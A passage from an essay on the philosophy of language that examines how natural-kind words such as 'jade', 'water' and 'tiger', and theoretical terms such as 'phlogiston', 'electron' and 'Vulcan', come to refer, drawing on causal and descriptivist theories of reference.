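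These are real ways of being wrong, but recognizing them doesn't help when later speakers disagree. Many physics textbooks of the mid-twentieth century used "mass" for relativistic mass. The physicists who wrote them could describe that quantity accurately, shared many beliefs with Newton, and no doubt thought they were continuing his use of the word. Under Iikawa and Sasaki's conditions, Newton's "mass" referred to relativistic mass if those physicists decide the matter, and to rest mass if today's physicists do. Iikawa and Sasaki accept that reference to natural kinds is "essentially a provisional phenomenon", because later theories may replace ours. But this doesn't settle which theory to follow when two meet the conditions equally well. Partial denotation gives a simpler account of Newton's word, on which neither answer is wholly right.

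## Samples that share no single underlying nature

Newton's word "mass" was connected with two quantities that agreed in everything he could measure. A simpler problem arises when the samples for a natural-kind word were never all of one kind. Under the rule for such words, something is gold if it is the same substance as most of the samples. If no single substance accounts for most of them, the rule doesn't determine what counts as gold.

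Kripke remarked that if speakers discovered that their samples of gold shared no single underlying nature, they might recognize two kinds of gold or drop the word. He didn't explain why they would choose one response over the other, or what "gold" had been true of before the discovery.

### Jade

Jewellers sell two minerals as jade. Nephrite is a silicate of calcium and magnesium, usually with some iron, and jadeite is a silicate of sodium and aluminium. The French chemist Alexis Damour showed in 1863 that they were different minerals, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* concludes that jade is therefore not a natural kind. People nevertheless went on using the word, and said that there were two kinds of jade rather than that jade did not exist.

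Putnam held that if H2O and the XYZ of his Twin Earth story had both been plentiful on Earth, there would have been two kinds of water, just as there are two kinds of jade. He added that a substance might have so many hidden structures that its superficial features would decide what counted as a sample of it. On this view, speakers intend a word to name a shared nature if there is one.

That makes the theory more flexible, but it must also specify how mixed the samples can be before appearance determines what the word refers to. If ninety samples are nephrite and ten are jadeite, jadeite is only a lookalike, as pyrites is for gold. If there are fifty of each, there are two kinds of jade. The rule doesn't cover the proportions in between.

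The proportions also changed over time. Chinese craftsmen had been carving nephrite for thousands of years when large amounts of jadeite began to arrive from Burma in the eighteenth century. The scholar Ji Yun recalled in the 1790s that people in his youth had not regarded the new green stone as jade, although by the time he wrote it cost far more than true jade. LaPorte, in his 2004 book on natural kinds, treats the episode as a real Twin Earth case in which speakers met a lookalike and eventually accepted it as jade. He takes this to show that their earlier use of the word had left open whether it applied to jadeite.

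A causal theorist can reply that the Chinese word *yu* used to refer to nephrite and later shifted. Ji Yun's contrast with "true" jade gives this some support. But *yu* may never have named a mineral, since a Chinese dictionary from around the year 100 defines it as a beautiful stone with five virtues. In that case, the word applied to jadeite once people admired it enough. The English word *jade* comes from a Spanish name for stones that the conquerors found in Central America, which were jadeite. Europeans then used it for Chinese carvings that were mostly nephrite, so its samples were mixed long before Damour analysed any of them.

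Putnam thought the two minerals called jade had "the same unique textural qualities". Hoefer and Martí disagree in *Water has a microstructural essence after all*. They point out that simple tests of colour and hardness tell the stones apart, and that each mineral's structure explains its own properties. They conclude that jade is not an example of different structures producing the same appearance, which they think happens very rarely. If they are right, badly mixed samples should be rare too. But if simple tests tell the stones apart, carvers and jewellers could have separated them and still found one word good enough, which suggests that they weren't trying to name a mineral.

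Stanford and Kitcher's definition has an odder result, which is that "jade" can turn out to refer to nothing. Jadeite and nephrite are both chain silicates, but so are several types of asbestos. If the foils include a piece of asbestos, the two stones share no inner constitution that the foils lack, so the word has no referent. As with "ruby", the sensible response is that "jade" is a jeweller's word and the definition was never meant to cover it.

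### What is in a glass of water

Critics have made a similar case about water, the theory's standard example, so the problem may not be limited to jade. Häggqvist and Wikforss (2018), in *Natural Kinds and Natural Kind Terms*, argue that Kripke and Putnam's account of kind words depends on micro-essentialism, which they think fails even for water. Micro-essentialism is the view that all members of a natural kind share a microstructure that explains their visible properties and that none of them could have lacked.

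Their first complaint is that "H2O" gives only a composition, two parts hydrogen to one part oxygen, which doesn't always identify a substance. For example, C3H8O may be propanol, isopropanol or methoxyethane, depending on how the atoms are joined. Hoefer and Martí answer that water has no such variants, and that being made of two hydrogen atoms and one oxygen atom is already a structural property of a molecule.

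The second complaint is that a glass of pure water isn't a heap of identical molecules:

- **Ions.** Some molecules are always passing a hydrogen nucleus to a neighbour, which leaves hydroxide (OH⁻) and hydronium (H3O⁺). At 25 °C a litre of water contains about 55 moles of H2O and only about 10⁻⁷ moles of hydronium, or one hydronium ion for every 550 million molecules. Even these are not simple units, since Water Structure and Science's *Hydrogen ions* describes them as clusters with further water molecules attached. Rare as they are, water's ability to conduct electricity depends on them.
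- **Clusters.** Hydrogen bonds link the molecules into groups that continually break up and re-form, at rates that vary with temperature and pressure.
- **Isotopes.** About 0.2 per cent of the molecules contain a heavier form of oxygen, and about 0.03 per cent contain deuterium, a heavier form of hydrogen.
- **Spin.** The two hydrogen nuclei in a molecule may have their spins aligned (orthowater) or opposed (parawater).

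Whether orthowater and parawater are one substance depends on the test. Mixing them increases entropy in a way that mixing two portions of the same substance does not, so by that test they are two substances. Under Gibbs's phase rule, another standard test, all water is one substance. The philosopher of chemistry Paul Needham prefers such large-scale tests to any appeal to microstructure. Michael Weisberg's 2006 paper *Water Is Not H2O* attacked the assumption that each everyday kind word corresponds to exactly one scientific kind.

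Hoefer and Martí accept the chemistry. They point out that Putnam wrote that "water" is true of whatever consists of H2O molecules, "or something like that". Their main reply is that water left alone settles into a state characteristic of its temperature and pressure. A bucket of pure parawater would turn into ordinary water within hours, and if God made a bucket of separate H2O molecules, they would soon form the usual ions and clusters. Hoefer and Martí conclude that water is essentially composed of H2O molecules in the configurations into which such molecules settle, and they treat the remaining details as minor.

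Häggqvist (2022), in *No, water (still) doesn't have a microstructural essence*, replies that the finer details of water's structure explain most of its properties. Its high boiling point, for example, depends on the hydrogen bonds between molecules, and nobody has yet derived the detailed structure of the liquid from the single molecule. He also doubts that there is one structure to be found. One could equally say that "the microstructure of Borneo" exists and could be specified. Physicists still disagree about the structure of liquid water. In *Why X-ray spectral features are compatible to continuous distribution models* (2019), Niskanen, Fondell and colleagues defended the view that it varies continuously, against others who regard it as a mixture of two local arrangements.

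Robin Hendry, another philosopher of chemistry, offers a more careful version of the essentialist view. He says water is the substance *formed* when H2O molecules come together and interact, whether or not any particular molecule survives. In *Structure, essence and existence in chemistry* (2023), Hendry adds that there is more than one kind of structure and that a substance's structure can depend on the scale of observation. Häggqvist grants that Hendry's description of water may be true, but doesn't think it explains water's properties.

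This dispute matters more for essences than for reference. To fix what "water" applies to, the causal theory requires a relation that holds among the samples but not between them and XYZ. Both being formed from H2O molecules is such a relation, even if that explains only part of how water behaves. Stanford and Kitcher asked only that a constitution be part of the total cause of each property on the list. The chemistry does count against theories on which a word refers to whatever explains most of what the namer perceives, since for water this may be the bonds between the molecules rather than the molecules themselves.

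Heavy water, in which deuterium replaces ordinary hydrogen, is an unsettled case. It would kill anyone who drank nothing else for long enough, but it is water if deuterium counts as hydrogen, as it officially has since chemists agreed in 1923 to classify elements by atomic number. Hendry thinks that decision followed the intentions of earlier chemists. Needham says the isotopic varieties are different substances whatever chemists call them. As with lead, it is hard to find anything in the samples that would settle this. Purity is also a problem, because tea is mostly H2O too, but people don't call it water. The psychologist Barbara Malt has studied why.

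A sceptic might go further and ask why XYZ shouldn't count as water if it had *all* the same observable properties. Hoefer and Martí reply that this story would contradict itself, because chemists could have discovered that the liquid on Twin Earth is XYZ only through experiments in which it behaved differently from H2O. This is a good reply to anyone who describes the case that way, but it doesn't establish how differently two samples must behave to count as different substances.

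### Tigers, elephants and ancestors

All gold atoms have 79 protons, but tigers, like dogs, have no defining gene or visible feature in common. *Thoughts of Real Kinds* reports that Ghiselin and the philosopher David Hull concluded that a species is a single scattered individual, rather like the Kennedy family, and not a class of similar things. On their view, an animal belongs to a species by descent, so two populations with separate origins would be two species, however alike they were.

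Descent can determine what counts as a tiger, as atomic number determines what counts as gold. If the same-kind relation for "tiger" is belonging to the same lineage as the samples, the word applies to an albino cub but not to Kripke's tiger-like reptile or Putnam's silicon-based animals on Mars. Putnam had thought that the answer for the Martian animals would depend on the context. The nature that the samples share is then their ancestry rather than their internal structure. Raatikainen, in *Natural Kind Terms Again*, sees no problem with this, because speakers can be just as ignorant of an animal's ancestry as of its anatomy.

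But tigers also share ancestors with lions and, further back, with trout. Deciding which descendants count as tigers requires an account of what a species is, and biologists have several. On one account, a species is a group of populations that can interbreed. On another, it is a separate branch of the tree of life, and on a third, it is a lineage adapted to its own way of living.

Raatikainen uses the African elephant to show how the choice of how to define a species affects real words. Most zoologists treated it as one species until genetic studies around 2010 led them to recognize two, the bush elephant and the forest elephant. These differ from each other as much as the Asian elephant does from the woolly mammoth, but they sometimes interbreed where their ranges meet. A biologist who emphasizes separate history will count two species, while one who emphasizes interbreeding has some reason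 to count one. The people who first called these animals elephants had no view on which criterion to use.

Speakers can easily keep the word "elephant", since it can refer to the whole family, including Asian elephants. Jade is different because no wider mineral kind includes both stones and excludes asbestos. When samples turn out to be mixed, speakers can more easily keep a kind word if a slightly broader natural group covers them all.

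The philosopher John Dupré draws a more radical conclusion, which he calls promiscuous realism. He holds that there are countless legitimate ways to sort living things, which cut across one another. Botanists long placed onions and garlic in the lily family, for example, but florists would not call them lilies. Dupré still calls himself a realist because the similarities behind each scheme are real. Raatikainen thinks the causal theory is compatible with this, provided that the kind is objective once someone has fixed the interest that guides the sorting. That seems right, but then the speaker's interest has to select the scheme, because samples alone cannot.

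### Devitt's defence of intrinsic essences

In his 2008 paper *Resurrecting Biological Essentialism*, Devitt rejected the consensus about species and argued that the essence of a species is at least partly intrinsic, and probably largely genetic. For example, Indian rhinoceroses have one horn and African ones have two. Devitt argued that something inside the animals must explain this, and that the explanation must involve what makes them Indian or African rhinoceroses. Otherwise it would not explain why the generalization holds for the species.

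He also distinguished the question of what makes a group of organisms a *species*, as opposed to a breed or a genus, from the question of what makes an organism a *tiger*. He thought his opponents had confused the two. The competing definitions of a species answer only the first question, he argued, so they do not rule out an intrinsic answer to the second.

The distinction is useful, but the two questions are less independent than Devitt suggests. If a species is a branch of the tree of life, then being on the branch already makes an animal a member. His argument from explanation is also open to challenge. Genes help to explain why a particular rhinoceros grows one horn, but it doesn't follow that those genes make it an Indian rhinoceros. A calf whose parents were both Indian rhinoceroses would still be an Indian rhinoceros if a mutation left it hornless. Devitt can allow that the essence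 is a loose set of genetic properties, no one of which is required, and in later work he added a historical component. With both changes, his view comes close to one that the American philosopher Richard Boyd had already proposed.

### Kinds held together by a mechanism

Boyd thought that many natural kinds are clusters of properties that tend to occur together because some mechanism keeps them together. He called these homeostatic property clusters, by analogy with the way a body keeps its temperature steady. In a species that reproduces sexually, interbreeding is part of the mechanism. *Thoughts of Real Kinds* explains that each gene has to work well with a more or less random selection of the others, or it will disappear from the population. This keeps the animals broadly alike, though no single feature has to be present in all of them.

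Hacking objected to counting such clusters as natural kinds. He thought they rest on family resemblance, and that "what puts things into a family is not nature but people in concert". Boyd (1991), in *Realism, Anti-Foundationalism and the Enthusiasm for Natural Kinds*, replied with three claims about any cluster that matters for explanation or prediction:

1. People have to discover its definition through research and can't settle it by convention.
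2. The causal structure of the world determines which properties belong to the cluster.
3. A word refers to the kind because of a suitable pattern of causal relations between members of the kind and uses of the word, whether or not anybody accepts the correct definition.

The last claim separates Boyd's view from the cluster theory of names that Kripke attacked. On that theory, the cluster consists of what speakers believe. On Boyd's, it consists of what is actually true of the animals, and speakers may be wrong about most of it. We can adapt the rule for kind words accordingly:

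*x is in the extension of T if and only if the mechanism that makes most of the actual samples of T alike also gives x enough of the properties that they tend to share.*

In clear cases this gives the same answer as before. A three-legged albino is still a tiger, and a lookalike from Mars is not, because a different mechanism produced it. Hybrids are harder to classify. Zoos have bred lions with tigers, and some of the female offspring are fertile. If breeders mate one of these females with a tiger, and do the same with her female descendants in each later generation, the average share of tiger ancestry rises from a half to three-quarters, seven-eighths and fifteen-sixteenths. At some point the descendants become tigers, but the word "enough" doesn't specify where, and the causal structure of the world doesn't seem to either. Hacking therefore has a point about the boundary of such a kind,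 though not about its centre.

Häggqvist and Wikforss hold that, to the extent that the cluster theory of kinds is correct, it doesn't vindicate Kripke and Putnam. Raatikainen disagrees, because he thinks the causal theory never required sharp boundaries and Field's notion of partial denotation can handle words whose reference is somewhat indeterminate. The arguments from ignorance and error require only clear cases in which speakers refer to something they can't describe correctly, and such cases remain even if a word's reference is indeterminate at the edges.

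Boyd also changed the account of what connects a word to a kind. *Boyd’s pragmatist theory of reference, maybe* (2018) explains that, on his view, a word refers to a kind if causal mechanisms tend, over time, to make what people say with it approximately true of that kind, regardless of how people introduced the word. People who thought whales were fish had habits of observing and dissecting animals that would eventually correct them, so their word referred to whales. This view resembles temporal externalism because it concerns how usage would develop, but the tendency already exists when someone speaks, so the reference of her words doesn't depend on later events. The view helps with old kind words that nobody can trace to a baptism. Its implications are less clear for communities that had no such habits, or whose inquiries would have gone wrong.

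### How many words the original theory fits

Wikforss recalls in *Are Natural Kind Terms Special?* that in 1962, before he held the causal theory, Putnam distinguished general words with a single criterion, such as "bachelor", from cluster words, such as "crow". Wikforss doubts that natural-kind words form a special class. She and Häggqvist recommend returning to a description theory in which some descriptions count for more than others and descriptions may mention unobservable properties.

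Hoefer and Martí object that this brings back the old problems. When Europeans first named platinum, any plausible set of descriptions would also have fitted palladium, which nobody had yet identified. But the metal they had was platinum, and Hoefer and Martí judge that they referred only to platinum. Because native platinum usually contains a little palladium, the example also depends on the word "most" in the rule.

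*Externalism without Essentialism* argues that once Putnam came to reject Kripke's essentialism, he had no general notion of sameness of substance and so could not support his own verdict about Twin Earth. Raatikainen answers critics of the water example with a point from the philosopher Gregory McCulloch. Externalists need only one possible case in which two things look the same to speakers but their words refer to different kinds. If water isn't such a case, gold can be. One such case is enough to defend externalism, but it doesn't show that most kind words work like "gold".

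Elements fit the original theory best. Compounds fit it if being formed from certain molecules is enough to count as a shared nature. Species fit only if that nature can be a shared history or a cluster of properties, and speakers must then accept uncertain boundaries. "Jade" doesn't fit, and neither do "weed" and "vegetable", which group plants by what people want from them.

Names of diseases show why one can't tell in advance which words have samples that share a single nature. From the sixteenth century, miners in parts of Germany and Bohemia died of what people called mountain sickness. Doctors identified it as lung cancer in 1879, and researchers later traced it to radon in the mines, a gas that nobody knew of until about 1900. Raatikainen cites this as a word whose users waited centuries to learn what it referred to. Some of the miners probably died of other lung diseases, but under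 the rule the word still refers to lung cancer if most of them had it. If the deaths had been evenly divided between cancer, tuberculosis and the effects of dust, the samples of "mountain sickness" would have shared no single nature, like those of "jade", and the people who used the word could not have known the difference.

Raatikainen concludes that the theory works best for kinds that people first pick out by perceiving samples, and that natural-kind words in other areas may work differently. He thinks the most theoretical words of fundamental physics may well get their reference from descriptions, because nobody has perceived a sample of what they stand for.

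## Words for things no one can point at

Nobody has ever pointed at an electron, so physicists can't have grounded "electron" in samples as people grounded "gold". But they could point at effects, such as the glow in a cathode-ray tube. Causal theorists therefore extended their account of grounding so that someone who observes certain effects can introduce a word for whatever kind of thing causes them. Philosophers call such a word a theoretical term if the supposed cause is unobservable.

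Thomas Kuhn thought this made grounding look simpler than it is. In an example that Kuukkanen reports, a teacher shows a student the deflected needle of a galvanometer, an instrument for detecting electric currents, and says that electric charge caused the deflection. Kuhn held that one demonstration would not be enough. The student would need to see several effects of electric charge, and also cases to which she might wrongly apply the term. (Holding a magnet near some galvanometers will move the needle too.)

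### Why scientific realists wanted the theory

Putnam took scientific realism to include the claims that the terms of a mature science typically refer and that its laws are typically approximately true. The description theory makes the first claim hard to defend. In *How to Define Theoretical Terms*, David Lewis held that a theoretical term names something if the theory that introduced it is true. But scientists have replaced most of their past theories, and if a term refers only to what fits its theory, many past terms referred to nothing.

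Kuhn made the problem worse by holding that a scientific revolution can change which things a natural-kind word applies to. Before Copernicus, astronomers counted the sun and the moon as planets but not the Earth. Kuhn therefore thought it incoherent to say, without qualification, that planets go round the Earth in Ptolemy's system and round the sun in Copernicus's. Sankey (2000), in *The language of science*, presents the causal theory as the basis of the realists' response.

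Putnam also described an argument he called a meta-induction. If none of the theoretical terms scientists used more than fifty years ago referred to anything, then today's terms probably don't either. He thought a good theory of reference had to block this argument.

The causal theory seems to explain how scientists can refer to the same things despite having different beliefs about them. In 1897 J. J. Thomson described the "corpuscles" in cathode rays, and in 1913 Niels Bohr described electrons as circling the nucleus in fixed orbits. Physicists now reject much of what both men believed. But if both were talking about whatever caused certain effects, they were talking about electrons and had some false beliefs about them, and later physicists know more about the same things.

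### How "phlogiston" came to be a problem

Many eighteenth-century chemists believed that combustible substances contain phlogiston and release it when they burn. Chemists now hold that a burning substance usually combines with oxygen from the air, and that phlogiston does not exist. Berent Enç in 1976 and Robert Nola in 1980 argued that the causal theory gives the wrong result here. If "phlogiston" referred to whatever is responsible for burning, it referred to oxygen, so the chemists who believed in phlogiston were right that it exists.

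In *Reference Failure and Scientific Realism*, Cummiskey (1992) concludes that a purely causal theory of reference makes realism trivial. Any set of effects presumably has some cause, so a theoretical term would refer no matter how bad its theory was. Devitt had written that a term is empty if no aspect of reality prompted its use, but something prompted chemists to talk about phlogiston. When Cummiskey raised this with him, Devitt suggested requiring that the aspect be *appropriate*. Cummiskey replies that this condition is uninformative until someone explains which aspects are appropriate.

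The causal theory's problem may be worse than this objection implies. A fire needs fuel and heat as well as oxygen, so "whatever is responsible for burning" doesn't pick out oxygen in particular. A speaker who knows a cause only by its effects may fail to name any one thing.

Enç also argued from a story like this one. Smith finds his lettuces destroyed and decides to call whatever did it "Snowwhite". The next morning his teacup is broken. He has no reason to say that Snowwhite did or didn't break it unless he has inferred something about what destroyed the lettuces, perhaps from teeth marks. Enç concluded that Smith couldn't use the name to refer to the culprit without some such belief. But the story seems to show only that Smith lacks evidence. When the London police knew nothing about Jack the Ripper beyond the murders they attributed to him, they could still ask whether he had committed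 another, and the question had an answer.

### The benefit of the doubt

Putnam did not accept that "phlogiston" referred to oxygen. Under his principle of the benefit of the doubt, when a speaker uses a description that fits nothing to specify what a word refers to, we should assume that she would accept reasonable reformulations of it. Bohr's early description of electrons was false, but he would have accepted a better one, and did in his later work, so his word referred to electrons from the start. Putnam thought that no reasonable reformulation would turn the description of phlogiston into a description of oxygen.

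Hao (2026), in *Refining the Causal Descriptivist Theory for Scientific Terms*, infers that Putnam's account of theoretical terms was never purely causal, because it requires a description to be at least approximately true. It is hard to say when a description meets this requirement. Putnam distinguished misdescribing something from describing nothing at all, but he gave no test for telling them apart.

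We can't reliably determine what a word refers to by asking what scientists would accept. The Irish chemist Richard Kirwan defended phlogiston in the 1780s by identifying it with hydrogen, then gave it up in 1791. By this test, "phlogiston" referred to hydrogen or to nothing, depending on whether we use the reformulation he first accepted or his final view.

A theory's success isn't a reliable test of whether its terms refer, either. In 1981 the philosopher Larry Laudan listed successful theories whose central terms, by today's standards, don't refer. The phlogiston theory was successful in its day, and it grouped burning, rusting and breathing together as processes of one type, as chemists still do. James Ladyman argues in *Structural realism versus standard scientific realism* (2011) that the phlogiston theory got some of the world's causal structure right and that some of its central terms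 can count as referring. He concludes that realists should not rest their case on reference.

Following Boyd, Cummiskey holds that scientists often introduce a term through a metaphor, which leaves them room to be wrong, but only within limits. For example, people spoke of electricity as flowing through a wire long before anyone knew what flowed. On his test, the term referred if researchers eventually find something roughly like what the metaphor suggests, and was empty otherwise. This fits the way science develops, but "roughly like" leaves almost as much room for disagreement as "reasonable" did.

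### How much to put in the description

The Greek philosopher of science Stathis Psillos stated a more exact condition. In *Causal descriptivism and the reference of theoretical terms* (2012), he defended a combination of causal and descriptive theories. (His "causal descriptivism" concerns how a theoretical term is first tied to something, whereas Kroon's and Lewis's concerned descriptions of how a speaker came by a word.) For a term *t* and observed phenomena φ:

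*t refers to x if and only if x causes φ and D(x).*

Here *D* describes how *x* is supposed to bring about the phenomena. For "phlogiston", *D* includes being released by a substance as it burns. Oxygen helps to cause burning, but it doesn't satisfy *D* because the burning substance takes it in. Nothing else satisfies *D* either, so "phlogiston" refers to nothing.

Psillos recognized that it is hard to say how much *D* should contain. We can see this by adding to the description of electrons step by step:

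| What *D* attributes to electrons | What fits |
|---|---|
| They help to produce the glow in a cathode-ray tube | The battery and the leftover gas, as well as electrons |
| They are also negatively charged particles, with far less mass for their charge than a hydrogen ion | Electrons |
| They also have an exact position and momentum at all times | Nothing |

The shortest description is as easy to satisfy as "whatever causes burning", and the longest leaves "electron" without a referent. The middle one gives the word the right referent, but physicists in 1900 believed everything in the table and had no way of knowing how much of it to include in the description.

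In 1999 Psillos required *D* to capture the properties that make a thing the kind of thing it is. He later asked only for stable properties that identify it. He also held that scientists generally take care to associate a term with enough description to single out its referent, but not so much that the next theory will leave the term without a referent. Hao objects that they can't have taken this care with electrons, since quantum mechanics overturned beliefs that had seemed completely secure.

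### Adding the apparatus

Hao proposes to keep the early physicists' description but restrict it to the conditions of their experiments. On her account, *D* has two parts:

- the causal properties that scientists attribute to the thing in explaining the phenomena;
- the experimental set-up in which the thing appears to have those properties, including how to build the apparatus and the conditions under which it works.

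Her main example is the cloud chamber, a container of vapour in which a charged particle leaves a visible trail of droplets. Physicists took the trail to show that an electron has a definite position and momentum. According to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, it can't have both exactly. If Δx is the uncertainty in its position, Δp the uncertainty in its momentum and ħ a very small constant, then:

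*Δx Δp ≥ ħ/2*

If the droplets locate an electron to within a tenth of a millimetre, the uncertainty in its momentum must be at least 5 × 10⁻³¹ kg m/s. For an electron with an energy of a million electronvolts, which is common in beta radiation, that is less than a billionth of its momentum. No cloud chamber could reveal an uncertainty that small, so the early description was correct within the limits of the apparatus.

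Physicists in 1900 couldn't have stated those limits in terms of ħ, but Hao thinks they didn't need to. They knew how to build the apparatus, and anyone who follows their instructions today will detect electrons. They also needed the causal properties in the first part of *D*, because a cloud chamber shows other charged particles too. Those properties also exclude phlogiston. Chemists could reliably repeat their experiments on burning, but nothing in them was released in the way phlogiston was supposed to be.

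Hao's requirement that the description be *exactly* true in its setting seems too strict. One property she cites is Thomson's finding that a corpuscle's ratio of mass to charge was about 1,400 times smaller than a hydrogen atom's. The modern figure is about 1,840. She explains that electrons "appear to" have a definite position because physicists can neglect quantum effects on that scale, but neglecting tiny effects can't explain the gap between 1,400 and 1,840. She could say that Thomson's word depended only on the vaguer claim that the ratio was far smaller. That is sensible, but then she must choose which of his claims go into *D*, and her set-up gives no rule for choosing. If "appear" instead meant only how things looked to the experimenters, "phlogiston" would again count as referring, because a burning log does look as if it is giving something off.

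Nola had noticed another awkward result, which is that scientists who fix what a term refers to by a causal power seem able to know a priori that the thing has that power. Hao replies that the description of that power helps to fix the reference but isn't part of the term's meaning, which consists of the referent alone. This explains how later physicists can talk about electrons without knowing anything about cloud chambers, and how "beta particle" and "electron" could refer to the same particles before anyone realized it. But it doesn't quite remove Nola's result, since Kripke held that someone who uses a stick to fix the length of a metre can know a priori that the stick is one metre long, even though this isn't part of what "metre" means.

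Physicists have also introduced terms before they had any effects to explain with them. Murray Gell-Mann proposed quarks in 1964 as part of a scheme for classifying particles, and experimenters found evidence of them only in the late 1960s. Hao says that in 1964 "quark" worked as the description theory says, standing for whatever fitted Gell-Mann's account, if anything did. The experiments then grounded the word. She compares this to a temperance society's chairman hearing that a man at the society's party is drinking a martini. At first "the man drinking a martini" refers only to someone who fits the description. Once the chairman has met the man he believes is drinking it, he can use the phrase to refer to him, even if the man's glass contains water.

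### Keeping to the range where a theory works

Descriptions of the apparatus aren't the only way to limit what *D* covers. Rivat (2025), in *How theoretical terms effectively refer*, limits it to the range of sizes, energies and other quantities over which the theory makes accurate predictions. On his account, a term refers to *x* under three conditions:

1. People use the term for a cause of certain phenomena, and *x* is such a cause within that range.
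2. *x* satisfies the core description by which the theory explains the phenomena.
3. The core description is itself restricted to that range.

Rivat illustrates this with Ernest Rutherford's discovery of the atomic nucleus. Rutherford's colleagues fired positively charged alpha particles at metal foil, and a few bounced back. In a head-on collision, an alpha particle turns back when all its energy of motion, *E*, has become electrical energy. For a nucleus with *Z* protons, this happens at a distance of

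*r = 2Ze² / (4πε₀E)*

where *e* is the charge of a proton and ε₀ is a constant. With gold (*Z* = 79) and an energy of 7.7 million electronvolts, *r* is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ metres, several thousand times smaller than the radius of the atom. The experiments therefore showed that the charge lay within a very small region, but not what was inside it. According to Rivat, "atomic nucleus" referred to something small, massive and charged. Treating the nucleus as a point helped with the calculations but played no part in fixing the reference.

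Physicists can sometimes estimate such a range before anyone has a better theory. Rivat rewrites Newton's law of gravitation with extra terms that allow for unknown physics at short distances:

*F = (GMm/r²) × (1 + b₁(r₀/r) + b₂(r₀/r)² + …)*

Here *r₀* is the distance at which Newton's law breaks down, and *b₁* and *b₂* are unknown numbers. General relativity suggests that *r₀* is about 9 millimetres for the Earth. At the Earth's surface, *r₀/r* is then roughly one part in 700 million, so if *b₁* is close to 1, the first correction is tiny and the new physics, whatever it is like, will hardly change the description there. Rivat takes this as a good reason to expect that "gravity" will keep its reference when the theory changes.

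This is an advantage over judging old terms by today's science, which later scientists may also replace. But the account depends on which descriptions count as core, and Rivat takes these as given. Nineteenth-century physicists thought light travelled through a material medium, the luminiferous ether. Psillos held that "ether" referred to the electromagnetic field, which plays much the same causal role. Rivat says it referred to nothing, because the ether's mechanical structure was part of its core description and went far beyond what anyone had tested. Describing the nucleus as a point also went beyond the tests, yet Rivat sets that description aside and counts "nucleus" as referring. He may be right that physicists cared more about the ether's structure than about the nucleus being a point, but the range over which a theory is accurate doesn't settle which mattered more to them.

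Hao objects that some terms refer even though the theory behind them isn't accurate over any range. Her example comes from the phlogiston theory itself.

### Priestley's jar of gas

In 1774, the English chemist Joseph Priestley used a lens to focus sunlight on mercuric oxide, a red powder, and collected the gas it gave off. A candle burned remarkably strongly in the gas, and he judged it five or six times better than ordinary air for breathing. He reasoned that a fire goes out in a closed jar because the air has absorbed all the phlogiston it can hold. He concluded that a gas in which things burned so well must have contained none to begin with, and called it "dephlogisticated air".

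The gas Priestley called "dephlogisticated air" was oxygen. If the term meant "air without phlogiston", it's hard to see how it could refer to oxygen, since there is no phlogiston for air to contain or lack. Hao thinks it did, because Priestley had isolated the gas, could say how to produce it and had correctly described what it did to a flame. The false theory suggested the name but didn't determine what it referred to.

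Kitcher had proposed in 1993 that different uses of the same term can refer in different ways. He called the range of ways in which a community can fix the reference of a term its *reference potential*. When Priestley reported that dephlogisticated air made a candle burn brightly, he was talking about the gas from his experiments, and what he said was true of oxygen. When he explained what dephlogisticated air was, he meant whatever fitted the description in the phlogiston theory, and the term referred to nothing. (Field's partial denotation, by contrast, connects a single use of a word with several things at once.)

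This lets a historian say that Priestley made discoveries about oxygen without crediting him with the modern theory. It also explains why chemists who rejected phlogiston could repeat his experiments and learn from his reports.

However, Kitcher's proposal makes Priestley's reasoning harder to follow. Suppose Priestley argued that dephlogisticated air keeps a candle burning because dephlogisticated air contains no phlogiston. On this proposal, the term may refer to oxygen the first time and to nothing the second. Priestley would then have changed the subject in the middle of a sentence, although he took himself to be explaining one gas throughout.

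A historian also needs a way to decide which uses refer to oxygen and which refer to nothing. Priestley could hardly say anything false about oxygen if only his true remarks counted as being about it. Kitcher looks to what the speaker intended on each occasion. That helps with laboratory reports, but Priestley usually both intended to talk about the gas in the jar and believed that it was air without phlogiston. Hao accepts that some of his uses are ambiguous. She says that he was referring to oxygen during his experiments and whenever he described them, which leaves it unsettled what his theoretical remarks refer to.

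The simpler view is that Priestley always referred to the gas and was wrong about its nature, like people who thought whales were fish. This preserves his reasoning, but it can't be extended to "phlogiston", because he never had a sample of phlogiston.

### When a word refers to nothing

Urbain Le Verrier, who had predicted Neptune from its effect on the orbit of Uranus, tried the same method on Mercury. Mercury's orbit turns slightly faster than the pull of the known planets can explain. In 1859 he proposed that an unseen body or group of bodies closer to the sun was responsible, and astronomers named the supposed planet "Vulcan". Nobody found it, and in 1915 Einstein explained the extra turning, about 43 seconds of arc per century, by the way the sun curves space-time.

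If "Vulcan" referred to whatever causes the extra turning of Mercury's orbit, it referred to the curvature of space-time, which is absurd. The hybrid theory avoids this by including the description "planet". On this theory, "Neptune" referred because a planet was responsible for the motions the name was introduced to explain, while "Vulcan" was empty because no planet was responsible for Mercury's.

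Words that refer to nothing are awkward for anyone who holds that a word's meaning is just its referent. "Vulcan does not exist" is true, and astronomers had to discover that it is, but on that view "Vulcan" has no meaning and it is unclear what the sentence means. Hao acknowledges that causal theorists need a separate account of such words.

Reinikainen accepts that theoretical terms such as "phlogiston" fail to refer because the associated description is false. On Reinikainen's purely causal view, words for perceptible things, such as "witch", fail instead because no property explains what the samples have in common. Suppose most of the women accused of witchcraft had really had strange powers, which came from Martian technology and not from the Devil. Reinikainen suggests we might then say that witches were real and that people had been wrong about the source of their powers. If so, the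 false belief about the Devil wasn't enough to make "witch" empty.

The philosopher Amie Thomasson invented a harder case, in which ornithologists name a new race of birds "Key sparrows", after the Florida Keys where they saw them, but every one turns out to be a robot that a birdwatcher planted to win fame. Thomasson thinks we would say that there are no Key sparrows. Reinikainen thinks that the ornithologists accidentally named the robots, which form a kind because they share a maker, design and purpose. This would match Kripke's judgement that cats could turn out to be demons. But the name "Key sparrow" contains the word "sparrow", so it is natural to stop using it for things that turn out not to be birds. If the ornithologists had called the creatures "zibs", it would be easier to agree that zibs were robots.

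Most of the people accused as witches were women, and all of them had accusers, so they did have some things in common. Reinikainen admits having no general answer to how much similarity is enough. The proposal also needs a boundary between theoretical terms and other words, which Reinikainen doesn't try to draw.

The Italian *mal'aria* means "bad air", and people first used the word for an unhealthy vapour that they believed rose from marshes and caused fevers. Later they used it for the disease itself. Like "phlogiston", the word failed to refer when people used it for the supposed cause, because no vapour causes malaria. It did refer to the disease, because doctors had patients to examine and a parasite explained their fevers. Many of those doctors believed in the vapour whichever way they used the word, so the false belief can't by itself explain why only one use failed.

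## What experiments on speakers have found

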